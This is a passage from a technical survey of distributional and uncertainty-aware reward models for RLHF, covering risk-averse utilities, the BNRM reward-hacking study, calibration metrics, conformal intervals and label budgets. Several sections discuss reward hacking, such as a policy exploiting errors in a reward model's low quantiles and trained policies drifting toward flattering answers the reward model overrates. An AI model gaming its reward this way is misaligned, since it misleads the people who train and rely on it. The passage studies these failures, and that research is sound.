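Dorka used the quantiles of his Quantile Reward Model to train a risk-averse policy. Its reward was the average over the distribution of

−exp(−λr)

This utility ranks responses exactly as the cautious formula does with β = 1/λ, since each is an increasing function of the other, but it gives a different training signal. With λ = 1 and no uncertainty, raising a response's reward from −1 to 1 adds 2.35 to the utility, while raising it from 1 to 3 adds 0.32. The cautious formula would add 2 in both cases. The utility therefore gives more weight to improving bad responses than good ones, even when the rewards are certain.

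Dorka trained two policies from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on the HH-RLHF prompts, one with this utility and one with the mean reward. The risk-averse policy ended with higher values for the quantiles from 0.05 to 0.25, and the two had similar mean rewards. Dorka measured these values with QRM itself, so they confirm that the training raised the intended quantities, but not that people would have found fewer responses terrible. A policy that exploited errors in QRM's low quantiles would have scored just as well.

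An outside score gives better evidence, and Fang and colleagues used one to test lower-quantile selection with their anchored Gaussian model. In best-of-N selection, they ranked responses by r + Φ⁻¹(q) · s, which penalizes the deviation s when q is below 0.5 because Φ⁻¹(q) is then negative. Lower quantiles selected responses with higher average scores from UltraRM, a larger reward model used as the standard, which gives each response one number and does not account for disagreement. Lower quantiles probably helped because the learned deviation was larger where the smaller model overestimated quality. The highest of 64 noisy scores tends to belong to a response that was scored too high by chance, and penalizing uncertain scores offsets some of that error.

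The Diffusion Reward Model gained much less from the same idea. Selecting responses by a lower bound on its sampled scores instead of their mean added between 0.06 and 0.38 points. Its samples come from a deliberately distorted distribution, so their spread may predict its errors poorly.

### Sparse factors in place of a penalty

In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026) try to prevent reward hacking through the design of the reward model. Their Bayesian Non-negative Reward Model (BNRM) computes the reward as θ · Φ, where θ records how strongly each of many learned factors is present in a response, and Φ contains the factors' weights, which are the same for all responses. Both vectors are random and non-negative. The randomness in θ represents variation in human judgement, and the randomness in Φ represents model uncertainty.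 Their prior distributions favour values near zero, and this sparsity is meant to provide most of the protection, because a factor such as length, which only sometimes accompanies quality, should end up with a weight close to zero. In a test where the worse response was deliberately longer and better formatted, the correlation between score and length was 0.12 for BNRM and 0.49 for a Bradley-Terry model.

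The researchers then used PPO to train two 8-billion-parameter Llama models and tested them on eight benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and coding. They report average gains of 12.15 and 6.57 points over the starting models, but the averages they print for the starting models do not match the individual scores. The individual scores give average gains of 7.5 and 0.2 points. Nearly all of the first model's gain comes from TriviaQA and Race. For the second model, four of the five other reward models produced a higher average than BNRM.

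Direct comparisons were more favourable. On the Arena-Hard prompts, GPT-4.1 preferred the first trained model to its starting point in 50% of cases and the starting point in 22%, with ties in the rest. Two human experts, who each judged 50 pairs without knowing which model wrote which response, preferred the trained model in 51% of cases and the starting model in 31%. These results show that training with BNRM improved the model, but not that the Bayesian design was responsible, since nobody compared these responses with those of a policy trained on a scalar reward. The lower correlation with length is better evidence for the design.

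### Whose preferences caution protects

Most of these methods subtract or divide by a variance regardless of its cause. Hahami and colleagues warn that the variance term is useful only if it tracks model uncertainty. A penalty on model uncertainty shrinks as the training data grow, and in the meantime it keeps the policy away from responses that nobody has checked. A penalty on rater disagreement does not shrink however many people vote, so a response that divides them still scores lower than one with the same average that everybody finds acceptable.

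The grant example shows who can lose. Mentioning the grant has a mean of +3.2 and a standard deviation of 8.4, because it costs most users 1 and gives a fifth of them 20, while leaving it out is worth 0 to everyone. Even a reward model that had learned this distribution perfectly would lead a cautious developer to leave it out:

| Rule | Effective reward for mentioning the grant |
| --- | --- |
| Mean | +3.2 |
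| 0.1-quantile | −1 |
| Mean minus 0.5 × standard deviation | −1.0 |
| Cautious exponential reward, β = 1 | −0.78 |

The exponential reward is negative for any β below about 4.5. The low quantile would be −1 regardless of the poorer students' gain, so, like the Borda count, it does not depend on the size of that gain. Applying such a rule would defeat the developer's purpose in learning a distribution, which was to detect the minority's need.

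Some methods build this choice into their definition of noise. In six of their seven settings, Banerjee and colleagues (2025) tell the judge that it represents a diverse population and should widen its range of scores when people would disagree strongly. They treat the midpoint of the range as the true reward and the width as noise, so training discourages contested texts even if every opinion about them is sincere.

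Defenders of caution reply that the worst experiences deserve extra weight. Dorka argues that even occasional bad responses can leave users dissatisfied, and in his experiment caution did not visibly lower mean reward. Caution can also protect a minority. If a response slightly pleased 80% of users and badly hurt the other 20%, it would win a majority vote, but a rule based on a low quantile would reject it. Siththaranjan and colleagues similarly used the 0.01-quantile to reject many harmful responses. The mean is not neutral either, because it gives weight to extreme preferences.

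The reply is strong when the bad outcome is real harm, as with dangerous medical advice, but weaker when the alternative also hurts someone, because the result then depends on where each person's zero is set. Suppose poorer students are at −20 if they never hear of the grant and 0 if they do, while richer students are at 0 without the information and −1 with it. Each student gains or loses as much as before, but the 0.1-quantile is now −20 for leaving the grant out and −1 for mentioning it, so the cautious choice is to mention it. A developer cannot learn these starting points from comparisons, so one who applies a low quantile to rewards learned that way is assuming something about who is badly off to begin with, usually without noticing.

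Developers can avoid part of the problem by penalising only model uncertainty. If each model in an ensemble predicts a whole distribution, developers can penalise the variance between the models' means and ignore the variance within each distribution. Ten models that all predict the 80–20 split for the grant answer have no variance between their means, so the answer keeps its full +3.2. If their means ranged from −5 to 10, developers would have reason to penalise the answer until someone collected more data. Developers can then decide separately and openly how to handle disagreement among people, and can choose differently for a medical service and a college adviser.

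## Testing whether a predicted reward distribution is right

A developer who penalises uncertain responses relies on the predicted uncertainty being right. Researchers often use the word calibration for three different properties of a reward model:

- its preference probabilities match the share of raters who prefer each response
- its distribution for a response matches repeated ratings of that response
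- its uncertainty is higher where it makes more errors

A model can have one of these properties without the others. Multiplying every mean and standard deviation in a Gaussian reward model by ten leaves its preference probabilities unchanged, so those probabilities can match the votes even when the predicted ratings are far outside the rating scale. Conversely, as an earlier example showed, a model that predicts each response's rating distribution exactly but draws the two scores independently can predict 75% support for a response that everyone prefers.

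Suppose a model is 99% sure about easy pairs and 90% sure about hard ones, and raters agree with it 80% and 60% of the time. Its uncertainty is higher where it makes more errors, but both probabilities are much too high. Now suppose every pair splits 70 to 30 and the model always predicts 70%. Its predictions match every vote share, but it is equally uncertain about every pair, so its uncertainty can't help find the errors. Best-of-N selection requires separating right from wrong answers to the same question. In their survey of uncertainty in language models, Zhang and colleagues describe a similar conflict in work on reasoning, where methods with good overall calibration often fail to make this separation.

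### Brier scores and expected calibration error

Suppose 70% of raters prefer response A to response B. On the Brier score, the average squared distance between prediction and vote, predicting 0.9 scores 0.7 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.9² = 0.25, and predicting 0.7 scores a better 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. The confident prediction does no better than 0.5. For a vote share p and a prediction q, the average score is

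p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The first term reflects disagreement among raters, and no prediction can reduce it. Datasets with more disagreement therefore produce higher Brier scores, even for a perfect model.

Training on majority winners encourages overconfidence, as it does in generative judges, and the effect grows with the size of the panel. The best prediction becomes the chance that a majority prefers A, rather than the share of raters who do. If 70% of raters prefer A, that chance is 78% with three raters, 84% with five and 98% with 25. Collecting more votes per pair therefore increases overconfidence if developers discard the counts and keep only the winner.

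Giving preferences of 51% and 99% the same hard label causes the loss of calibration, whether developers use the Bradley-Terry loss or the Brier score. Hahami and colleagues attribute both the shared label and the loss of calibration to the Bradley-Terry loss, and they recommend the Brier score instead.

Each pair in RewardBench has one response labeled as better, so the anchored Gaussian model's Brier scores measure how much probability the model puts on that response, not how well it predicts the split when annotators disagree.

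Expected calibration error (ECE) groups similar predictions into bins, measures the gap between the average prediction and the observed frequency in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of predictions in its bin. If 60 predictions in one bin average 0.9 and come true 80% of the time, and 40 in another average 0.6 and come true 65% of the time, the ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08.

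Errors within a bin can cancel, so a model that predicts 70% for two pairs with vote shares of 50% and 90% has an ECE of zero. *RewardUQ* counts every pair in both orders, with opposite labels, so a model that always predicted 50%, whatever the responses, would also have an ECE of zero in that paper's test. The criterion for pairwise calibrated rewards is stricter because it compares the prediction with the vote share for each pair separately.

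### Comparing the diffusion model with repeated ratings

Testing a whole distribution requires several ratings of the same response. Wang and colleagues, who developed the Diffusion Reward Model (DRM), used the individual HelpSteer2 ratings, which run from 0 to 4. For helpfulness, raters differed by at least two points on 43% of responses, formed separate clusters on 28%, and gave both low and high ratings on 24%. The figures for correctness were almost the same. In MultiPref, raters took opposite sides on overall quality in 46% of pairs but agreed completely about harmlessness in 87%.

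The researchers interpret the clusters as more than scatter around a mean, but a handful of ratings can't establish this. Suppose the ratings come from a single-peaked distribution, with probabilities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 on the five scores. Three independent ratings will still have at least one unused score between the lowest and highest 40% of the time.

The table compares DRM's samples with the human ratings of each response. The global prior is the dataset's overall distribution of ratings, used as the prediction for every response. The Wasserstein distance is in rating points. The Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergence and the L1 distance compare the probabilities of each score separately and ignore how far apart the scores are. The L1 distance is the sum of the absolute differences between those probabilities. Lower is better throughout.

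| Prediction | Helpfulness: Wasserstein | JS | L1 | Correctness: Wasserstein | JS | L1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DRM | 0.804 | 0.215 | 0.907 | 0.846 | 0.251 | 1.006 |
| Global prior | 1.030 | 0.231 | 1.012 | 1.019 | 0.224 | 0.994 |
| One Gaussian for all responses | 1.032 | 0.254 | 1.054 | 1.024 | 0.252 | 1.052 |
| Single value | 1.032 | 0.254 | 1.407 | 0.995 | 0.415 | 1.386 |

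DRM is best on all three measures for helpfulness. For correctness, it has the lowest Wasserstein distance, but the global prior is better on the other two measures. DRM therefore seems to put its probability in roughly the right part of the scale, but the exact shape of its distribution is less reliable. A model could get the location roughly right by predicting the average rating well. The comparison lacks a baseline that puts the same fixed spread around a good scalar prediction for each response. That baseline would show whether DRM has learned anything more about disagreement than a fixed spread captures.

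We also shouldn't compare 0.804 with zero, because even a perfect prediction can differ from a small sample of ratings. For example, if raters split evenly between 0 and 4 and a response gets three ratings, a perfect prediction has an average Wasserstein distance of 1.0 from those ratings.

A second test checks more directly whether the predicted distribution reflects disagreement between raters. For helpfulness, DRM's samples formed several separate peaks for 37.6% of responses whose ratings differed by at most one point, 55.5% of those whose ratings differed by at least two, and 63.2% of those with both low and high ratings. Several peaks are more common when raters disagree, but they are also common when raters nearly agree. Combined with the frequencies above, these figures imply that several peaks raise the chance of a gap of at least two points from 43% to 53%, so nearly half the responses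 identified as contested this way would be false alarms.

### Rejecting uncertain decisions

Wang and colleagues also tested whether DRM's uncertainty predicts its errors. For a pair of responses, let p be the probability that a sampled score for one is higher than a sampled score for the other. Their uncertainty measure is

1 − |2p − 1|

which is 1 when p is 0.5 and 0 when one response always scores higher. In best-of-N selection, they used the probability that the runner-up beats the winner. They then discarded the most uncertain 30% of decisions. The last column follows from the other two.

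| Task | Accuracy on all | On the 70% kept | On the 30% rejected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RMB, helpfulness pairs | 80.8% | 88.1% | 64% |
| RMB, harmlessness pairs | 74.0% | 78.5% | 63% |
| MATH, best-of-N | 50.8% | 57.0% | 36% |
| GPQA, best-of-N | 44.7% | 48.3% | 36% |
| MBPP+, best-of-N | 69.4% | 70.4% | 67% |

The uncertainty is clearly useful on RMB and MATH, but on MBPP+, a programming test, the rejected decisions were almost as accurate as the others. Across the five tasks with checkable answers, the average gain was 2.8 points.

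These gains may not require a distribution. A scalar reward model can also reject the pairs whose scores are closest, and *RewardUQ* lists several earlier methods that use this gap to measure uncertainty. DRM's measure depends on both the gap and the spread of its samples. Wang and colleagues don't report how much accuracy a scalar model gains by rejecting its closest pairs.

### Four uncertainty methods in RewardUQ

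*RewardUQ*, published in February 2026, compares estimates of model uncertainty. Each method predicts a score and a standard deviation, and the interval for a response is the score plus or minus a multiple of that deviation. The deviation comes from one of four sources:

| Method | Source of the spread |
| --- | --- |
| Ensemble of heads | 20 small networks on top of one frozen backbone |
| Ensemble of adapters | 8 sets of small added weights that modify every layer of the backbone |
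| Dropout | 20 runs that randomly switch off parts of a model trained with direct preference optimisation, whose probabilities imply a reward |
| Bayesian linear head | a Gaussian distribution over the final weights, with a frozen backbone |

The two ensembles can also use a penalty that keeps the scores near zero, so that arbitrary offsets between members don't inflate the standard deviation.

A prediction counts as confident if the intervals of the two responses don't overlap. Let T and F be the numbers of true and false predictions, and CT and CF the numbers of these that are confident. The ranking score is

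CT / (T + 0.2F) − CF / (F + 0.2T)

Suppose a model ranks 80 of 100 pairs correctly, 50 of them confidently, and makes 5 of its 20 errors confidently. Its score is 50/(80 + 0.2 × 20) − 5/(20 + 0.2 × 80) = 0.46. The weight of 0.2 is a compromise between 0 and 1. A weight of 0 would ignore overall accuracy and compare only how often the model is confident when it is correct and when it is wrong, while a weight of 1 would give the share of all predictions that are confident and correct minus the share that are confident and wrong.

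Accuracy still strongly affects the score. A scalar model with no uncertainty estimate has intervals of zero width, so all its predictions count as confident. If it ranks 90 pairs correctly, it scores 90/92 − 10/28 = 0.62, well above the model in the example.

The researchers say their ranking strategy combines accuracy and calibration, but they use calibration only as a filter. Among training settings with an ECE of at most 0.05 and a similar error of at most 0.01 for the upper and lower bounds on preference probabilities, they pick those with the highest ranking score. The error for the bounds counts only observed frequencies outside them, so bounds of 0% and 100% would always pass.

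The experiments used three preference datasets for training and RewardBench for the final test. The starting model mattered more than the uncertainty method. Models that started from Skywork-Reward-V2, which its developers had already trained on about 26 million preference pairs, did better than those that started from the general-purpose Qwen3. The difference was largest for the two methods with a frozen backbone, since they can't improve the backbone's features. With Qwen3, these two methods did worse than the adapter ensemble and dropout.

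The Bayesian linear head had the highest score in most settings, but the ensemble of heads beat it after training on UltraFeedback. Gains diminished as models got larger, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence. Calibration differed little between methods, and expected calibration error was below 0.1 in most cases. The results support choosing a good starting model first. They are weaker evidence about which uncertainty estimate would best prevent reward hacking, because the study trained no policies.

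### Conformal prediction

Interval coverage is the share of ratings that fall inside the predicted intervals. If a model gives 90% intervals for 1,000 responses, about 900 of the ratings should fall inside. Conformal prediction adjusts any model's intervals to reach the target coverage, using a calibration set of rated responses not used in training.

In the simplest version, developers compute the model's absolute error on each calibration response and sort the errors. With 19 responses and a target of 90%, they take the 18th smallest error, say 1.2, and predict that a new rating will lie within 1.2 points of the model's score. The new error is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 20th among the 20 errors, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 18. This holds even if the model is poor, but it requires the calibration and test cases to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling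 them would not change their joint distribution.

The coverage guarantee holds only on average across responses. If 80% of responses are easy and their intervals always contain the rating, while the intervals for the other 20% contain it only half the time, overall coverage is 90%. Intervals of the same width for every response can also reach the target, but their width doesn't show which scores are unreliable.

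*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces UARM, a method designed to produce prediction intervals whose width varies with the response. UARM learns quantiles of the rating with the pinball loss, and these divide the rating scale into K intervals, each meant to hold an equal share of the probability. For each calibration response, UARM tries the shortest single interval, then the shortest block of two neighbouring intervals, and so on, and records how many intervals are in the first block that contains the actual rating. It then chooses one number of intervals for all responses, large enough to reach the coverage target. With ten accurate intervals and a target of 90%, that number would be about nine.

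The coverage proof works only if larger blocks contain the smaller ones, which they do if every rating distribution has a single peak. But if four intervals have lengths of 1, 9, 2 and 2, the shortest interval is the first, while the shortest adjacent pair is the last two, which excludes the first. Pan and colleagues state the single-peak assumption for their theorem about individual responses, but their proof of average coverage also uses it. So neither proof applies to a response that half the raters score 1 and half score 5.

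### Reweighting policy updates by interval width

UARM uses the interval widths to change the advantages that GRPO computes from a group's rewards. In Pan and colleagues' example of a group of four responses, the reward model gives a helpful response 8 and mistakenly gives a long, repetitive one 20. The group's average is 9, so the helpful response gets an advantage of −0.15 and the repetitive one gets +1.66.

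The method converts each width into a noise variance n_i. It subtracts the average noise from the group's variance to estimate the signal variance S, and computes

advantage = S / (S + n_i) · (r_i − average) / √S

where r_i is the predicted median. Suppose the noise variance is 100 for the repetitive response and 1 for the other three. The group's variance is about 44, so S is about 18. The repetitive response's advantage falls from 1.66 to 0.40, as intended. But the helpful response's advantage goes from −0.15 to −0.22, because the average still includes the mistaken 20 and the method now divides by a smaller number. Weighting the average by 1/n_i, as RAPO does with its variances, would lower it to about 5.4 and give the helpful response a positive advantage.

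The formula also makes the noise variance four times too high. It divides the full width of the 90% interval by 1.64, but for a Gaussian that width is 2 × 1.64 standard deviations. If the true noise exceeds a quarter of the group's variance, the estimated signal drops to a tiny constant and the group has almost no effect on training. The width also includes rater disagreement, so the method weakens the signal from contested responses as well as from unfamiliar ones.

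Pan and colleagues tested the reward model on the HelpSteer, UltraFeedback and PKU-SafeRLHF datasets. They measured prediction error on the half of the test responses where each method's predictions were most certain. R² is the share of variation in the ratings that the predictions explain.

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random half | 0.357 | 0.563 | 0.850 |
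| Best other method | 0.527 | 0.770 | 0.955 |
| UARM | 0.543 | 0.794 | 0.985 |

UARM also had the lowest squared and absolute errors on all three datasets. These results suggest that its uncertainty estimates help identify reliable scores, though more accurate predictions would raise R² even if the uncertainty estimates were no better. The researchers don't report how often ratings fell inside the intervals, so the experiments don't test coverage. They claim in the abstract that UARM reduces reward hacking and improves alignment, but their experiments include no policy training, and they leave broader tests to future work.

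### When the policy leaves the calibration data

Policy training changes the distribution of responses, which breaks the exchangeability that the guarantee requires. Suppose 1% of the reference policy's answers flatter the user, and the reward model scores those answers one point higher than others. The reward model's intervals contain the true rating for 91% of ordinary answers but for none of the flattering ones. Coverage on the calibration data is 0.99 × 0.91, or 90%. With a KL coefficient of 0.2, training multiplies the odds of flattery by about 148, so flattering answers make up 60% of the output. Coverage then falls to 0.40 × 0.91, or 36%.

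Coverage can't fall by more than the total variation distance between the old and new distributions. In the example the distance is 0.59, so the bound guarantees only 31% coverage. *C-GRPO* (2026) extends a bound of this kind to policy training. It calibrated a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on school mathematics with a target of 88%, then tested it on increasingly different questions. Coverage stayed well above the bound, even on the difficult science questions of GPQA-Diamond. That is encouraging for new subjects, but training against a reward model's scores pushes the policy toward the reward model's mistakes, which a change of subject doesn't do.

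Developers can try to correct for the change by weighting each calibration response by its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. *Range-GRPO* (2026) builds its reward intervals with a version of this method and notes that UARM makes no such correction. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) explains that these probabilities are usually impractical to compute for complex outputs, but that language models are an exception because they generate text one token at a time. *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Horizon* (Gan, Lu and colleagues, 2025) used weighted samples to build intervals for returns and improved coverage in small control tasks such as Mountain Car.

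Large shifts leave little data to reweight. In the flattery example, a calibration set of 1,000 answers would contain about ten flattering ones, and these would carry 60% of the total weight. If it contained none, reweighting could not correct the intervals. The error bound in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) also grows as the policy writes responses that are rare in the reward model's training data, and it doesn't apply if the policy writes responses that could never occur there.

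Developers don't need weights if they collect new ratings of the policy's own responses. A hundred ratings would easily reveal a fall in coverage from 90% to 36%, and developers could use them to recalibrate the intervals. Further training would change the policy again, so they would have to repeat the process. Pan and colleagues leave this continuing calibration to future work.

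## How much data a distribution needs

A hundred new ratings can show that a reward model's intervals no longer fit, but learning a distribution takes many more. Fitting a reward distribution requires labels, learning a return distribution requires experience, and scoring each response requires computation. A design that needs less of one can need a lot of another.

### Why spread takes more labels than a mean

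Suppose n raters score one response and their scores follow a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation σ. The average score has a standard error of σ/√n. The usual estimate of the variance has a relative error of √(2/(n − 1)). For n = 5 this is 71%, the figure Hahami and colleagues report for an ensemble of five.

| Number of scores | Standard error of the mean | Relative error of the variance |
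| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.71σ | 141% |
| 5 | 0.45σ | 71% |
| 20 | 0.22σ | 32% |
| 201 | 0.07σ | 10% |

If scores are Gaussian with a true variance of 1, a variance estimate from five scores could easily be 0.3 or 1.7. The error depends on the distribution's shape. When raters split evenly between 1 and 5, the estimate's relative error is only 32%, because almost every panel of five contains both opinions. When 95% of raters give a 5 and the rest give a 1, the error is 187%, and 77% of panels contain no 1. A panel of five is therefore much more likely to detect an even split than a rare strong objection.

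Small samples cause the largest errors in rules that depend on the lowest scores. Hahami and colleagues show that direct estimates of the cautious exponential reward from a few scores are too high on average. In the earlier example, where 80% of the scores are 1 and the rest are −1, the cautious reward at β = 0.1 is −0.84, but estimates from five draws average −0.26. About a third of those five-draw samples contain no −1, so they give an estimate of 1.

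A reward model can estimate variance more accurately by pooling similar responses. Fifty responses with five ratings each give a variance estimate with a relative error of 10%, if all fifty share the same variance. With only one rating per response, the model must compare each rating with its own prediction of the mean, and any error in that prediction gets counted as disagreement between raters. If the true variance is 1 and the predicted mean is off by one point, the apparent variance is 2.

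### Many pairs once or fewer pairs several times

A developer with money for 1,000 votes could collect one vote on each of 1,000 pairs or five votes on each of 200. The better choice depends on what the model should learn.

A vote on a new pair makes an estimate of the average win rate more precise than a repeat vote on the same pair does. Suppose the share of raters who prefer the first response averages 60% across pairs, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. One vote on each of 1,000 pairs estimates the average with a standard error of 1.5 points. Five votes on each of 200 pairs give a standard error of 2.0 points, so collecting five votes per pair takes about 1.7 times as many votes to reach the same precision.

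With only one vote per pair, the overall vote share does not show how much raters disagree. If 60% of votes favour the first response, raters might split 60 to 40 on every pair, or they might all agree on every pair and favour the first response in 60% of them. A second vote on each pair distinguishes these cases, because two raters agree 52% of the time in the first case and always in the second. A model that can predict the winner from the text can also distinguish them using single votes, but then the result depends on the model's ability as well as on the raters. Repeated votes are therefore particularly valuable in test data, even if most of the training budget goes to new pairs.

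Even repeated comparisons of the same pair do not determine the scale of a Gaussian reward model, so a developer who needs that scale has to spend part of the labeling budget on ratings or anchor labels.

The choice between the two designs would be easy to test with existing data. In MultiPref, four raters judged each pair, so researchers could train one model on a single random vote from every pair and another on all four votes from a quarter of the pairs. Fang and colleagues instead used all the votes and compared two ways of storing them. With their smallest backbone, which has 1 billion parameters, the results for Bradley-Terry models on RewardBench were mixed:

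| Training data | Accuracy, soft labels | Accuracy, majority votes | Brier score, soft labels | Brier score, majority votes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MultiPref | 44.7% | 58.6% | 0.264 | 0.310 |
| HelpSteer2 | 72.2% | 73.5% | 0.204 | 0.198 |
| HelpSteer3 | 69.1% | 64.8% | 0.222 | 0.252 |
| PersonalLLM | 71.3% | 68.6% | 0.239 | 0.270 |

Soft labels improved the Brier score on three datasets and accuracy on two. On MultiPref they improved the Brier score but made the ranking much worse. Keeping the vote counts seems to help a model's probabilities more reliably than its rankings, but this comparison does not show whether the extra votes were worth their cost.

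### The convergence rate of the anchored Gaussian model

The anchored Gaussian model adds two threshold labels per response to the comparisons. Fang and colleagues prove an upper bound on the error in its mean and in the logarithm of its standard deviation. They treat the backbone's features as given and assume that both quantities change smoothly with those features. The estimator builds each function from K simple pieces, such as segments of a curve. Leaving out constants, the error is at most about

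K^(−α/d) + (1/λ)√(K / n_pref) + √(K / n_anc)

Here α measures smoothness, d is the number of features, λ is the weight of the anchor loss, and n_pref and n_anc are the numbers of comparisons and anchored responses. More pieces fit the true functions more closely but are harder to estimate, and the best K balances these effects. With n as the smaller of the two dataset sizes, the error then shrinks at least as fast as

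n^(−α / (2α + d))

The error falls as a power of the smaller dataset's size, and it falls more slowly with more features or less smooth functions. With α = 2 and d = 4, the rate is n^(−1/4), so halving the error requires both datasets to be 16 times as large. Language models use thousands of features, and with d = 4,096, halving the error would require datasets 2^2050 times as large by the same formula. The real model avoids this by using linear heads, which are far simpler than the functions in the theorem. However, it also trains the backbone, which the theorem does not cover.

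The smaller dataset limits the rate because more data of one kind cannot remove the sampling error from the other. If anchors are scarce, more comparisons cannot determine the scale. Scarce comparisons also limit the rate, even though two accurate pass rates already determine a response's mean and deviation. In the proof, only the anchor loss pulls the estimates towards the true values and the comparisons add noise, so a small set of comparisons can pull the joint estimate away from the estimate the anchors alone would give. Developers could avoid this by giving the comparisons less weight, so the limit comes partly from the fixed weights in the loss.

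With the weight λ = 0.1 used in the language-model experiments, the comparison term in the bound is ten times as large as the anchor term when the datasets are the same size. Making the terms equal would take 100 times as many comparisons as anchored responses. This ratio comes from an upper bound, so it is not a recommendation for how to divide a budget between the two.

### Training with half the anchors

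Fang and colleagues trained the 1-billion-parameter version with between 10% and 100% of the anchor labels to see how many the method needs. With half of the labels, the anchored models ranked RewardBench pairs almost as accurately as with the full set, and still more accurately than nearly all the baselines.

Halving the labels is a more informative test where the full set helped more. With all the anchors, the Skywork version beat the best baseline by 8.4 points on MultiPref, 2.5 on HelpSteer3, 1.4 on HelpSteer2 and 0.4 on PersonalLLM. MultiPref is therefore the most demanding test, whereas halving the labels cannot lower the score much on PersonalLLM, where the full set added less than half a point. The versions with DeepSeek anchors did not consistently beat the best baseline even with every label.

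RewardBench measures ranking, which requires less information than estimating spread well. In the researchers' simulation, where they knew the true means and deviations, performance averaged over 20 random seeds kept improving as they added anchors. They also corrupted up to 40% of the anchor labels, introducing the kind of errors that human anchors would contain. Performance fell gradually but stayed above that of the plain Gaussian model.

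### Quality labels in Region Flooding Tuning

Region Flooding Tuning uses a label of good, normal or bad to restrict where a categorical model puts its probability. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* calls the method data-efficient and tests this in the role-playing experiment mentioned earlier. Six experts labelled 31,000 training items, and the researchers accepted a label only if at least two experts agreed. They added an equal amount of general preference data without quality labels. The test set had 500 questions with 5 to 10 responses each. The general data raised the overall score by 2.8 points for the Bradley-Terry model, 3.7 for the Bradley-Terry model weighted by quality labels, 3.8 for OPRM and 4.8 for OPRM with Region Flooding Tuning.

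The experiment supports the claim that developers can label one domain carefully and add cheaper comparisons from other domains. But every method gained from the extra comparisons, so most of the 4.8 points did not depend on Region Flooding Tuning. The experiment also kept the number of quality labels fixed, so it doesn't show whether 3,000 would have worked nearly as well as 31,000. Training with several smaller sets of quality labels would answer that.

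Quality labels appear to improve absolute scores more than rankings. Region Flooding Tuning raised the 32-billion-parameter model's accuracy in assigning RewardBench responses to the three quality levels from 81.0% to 90.9%. It also cut the expected calibration error from 10.6% to 5.2%, but slightly lowered the model's average ranking score. GPT-4o helped produce the quality labels for both training and testing, so part of the improvement may reflect agreement with GPT-4o.

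The labels also cannot replace the comparisons. A model trained to predict the three quality levels, with responses ranked by the resulting average, scored 70.6 on the four general benchmarks, while OPRM scored 74.2 without any quality labels. Three levels are too coarse to rank many responses that people can easily tell apart side by side.

### When a return distribution saves no experience

Predicting the whole distribution of returns may not help an algorithm find a good policy after fewer attempts. In *A Comparative Analysis of Expected and Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Lyle, Bellemare and Castro proved that distributional and ordinary methods behave alike in many tabular settings, where the algorithm stores a separate estimate for every state and action, and in some linear ones.

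The tabular argument is short. Suppose the algorithm stores a categorical distribution with mean Q, and a new observation suggests a distribution with mean T. It gives the new distribution a weight of α and the old one a weight of 1 − α, so the new mean is

(1 − α)Q + αT

An ordinary method makes exactly this update. With Q = 1, T = 3 and α = 0.1, both methods get 1.2. C51's projection onto fixed scores does not change the mean as long as every return lies within the grid. If both methods start with the same means and choose actions by the mean, they keep choosing the same actions and collecting the same data, so the distribution has no influence on learning.

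A linear model can work the same way. Let φ be the features of a state and action, and let w_i · φ be the predicted probability of score z_i. If the target probability is t_i, a squared-error step changes each w_i by α(t_i − w_i · φ)φ. Multiplying each change by its score z_i and adding the results gives the change in the weights of the mean, α(T − Q)φ, which is again the ordinary update.

The equivalence fails when the algorithm uses a different loss, a projection that changes the mean, or a neural network that shares its layers across all predictions. Predicting a distribution may help representation learning by teaching the network more useful features, a benefit for which Zhou and colleagues cite Lyle and colleagues. That benefit cannot arise in a table, which has no shared features.

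### Bounds that improve when returns vary little

*The Benefits of Being Distributional* (2023), by Kaiwen Wang and colleagues, proves that learning a distribution can give tighter bounds when the best policy's expected cost is low. The bounds cover regret, the total reward an algorithm loses while learning compared with the best policy, and related measures of how far a learned policy falls short. Ordinary worst-case bounds on regret grow with √K over K episodes. The leading term in the paper's small-loss bounds grows with √(C*K), where C* is the best policy's expected cost on a scale from 0 to 1. For 10,000 episodes and an expected cost of 0.01, the square root falls from 100 to 10.

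*More Benefits of Being Distributional* (2024) replaces the cost in the bound with the variance of the return. This second-order bound is tighter because a cost C between 0 and 1 satisfies C² ≤ C, so its variance cannot exceed its mean. For example, a policy whose cost is always 0.6 has a high mean cost but no variance, and only the second-order bound is smaller as a result.

Both results assume that the model can represent the true distributions. For tasks with several steps, they also assume completeness, which means that applying a Bellman backup to any distribution the model can represent gives another it can represent. The results for exploration also require the environment to have a simple underlying structure. They are upper bounds, so they show that certain distributional algorithms learn quickly, but not that every ordinary algorithm must learn slowly.

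When variance is low, each observation gives more information about the mean, so fewer are needed. If returns lie between 0 and 1, a standard bound based only on this range requires about 18,400 observations to guarantee an error below 0.01 with 95% confidence. A bound that uses the variance requires about 400 if the standard deviation is 0.05, but offers no advantage if it is 0.5, the largest possible value.

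Within one state, a simple average is already more accurate when the variance is low. Learning a distribution helps when one model learns from several states with different amounts of noise. Suppose two kinds of state provide equally many observations of the same unknown value, with standard deviations of 0.1 and 1. Least squares weights them equally, but weighting each observation by the inverse of its variance reduces the error variance by a factor of about 25. A model trained with a likelihood loss can learn such weights. Zhou and colleagues point out that minimizing squared error implicitly treats the noise as equal everywhere.

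The proof for Q♯ does not require completeness. A fixed reference policy finishes every response, so the observed rewards are direct samples from a fixed target distribution, and the model only has to be able to represent that distribution.

### Quantile learning with noisy rewards

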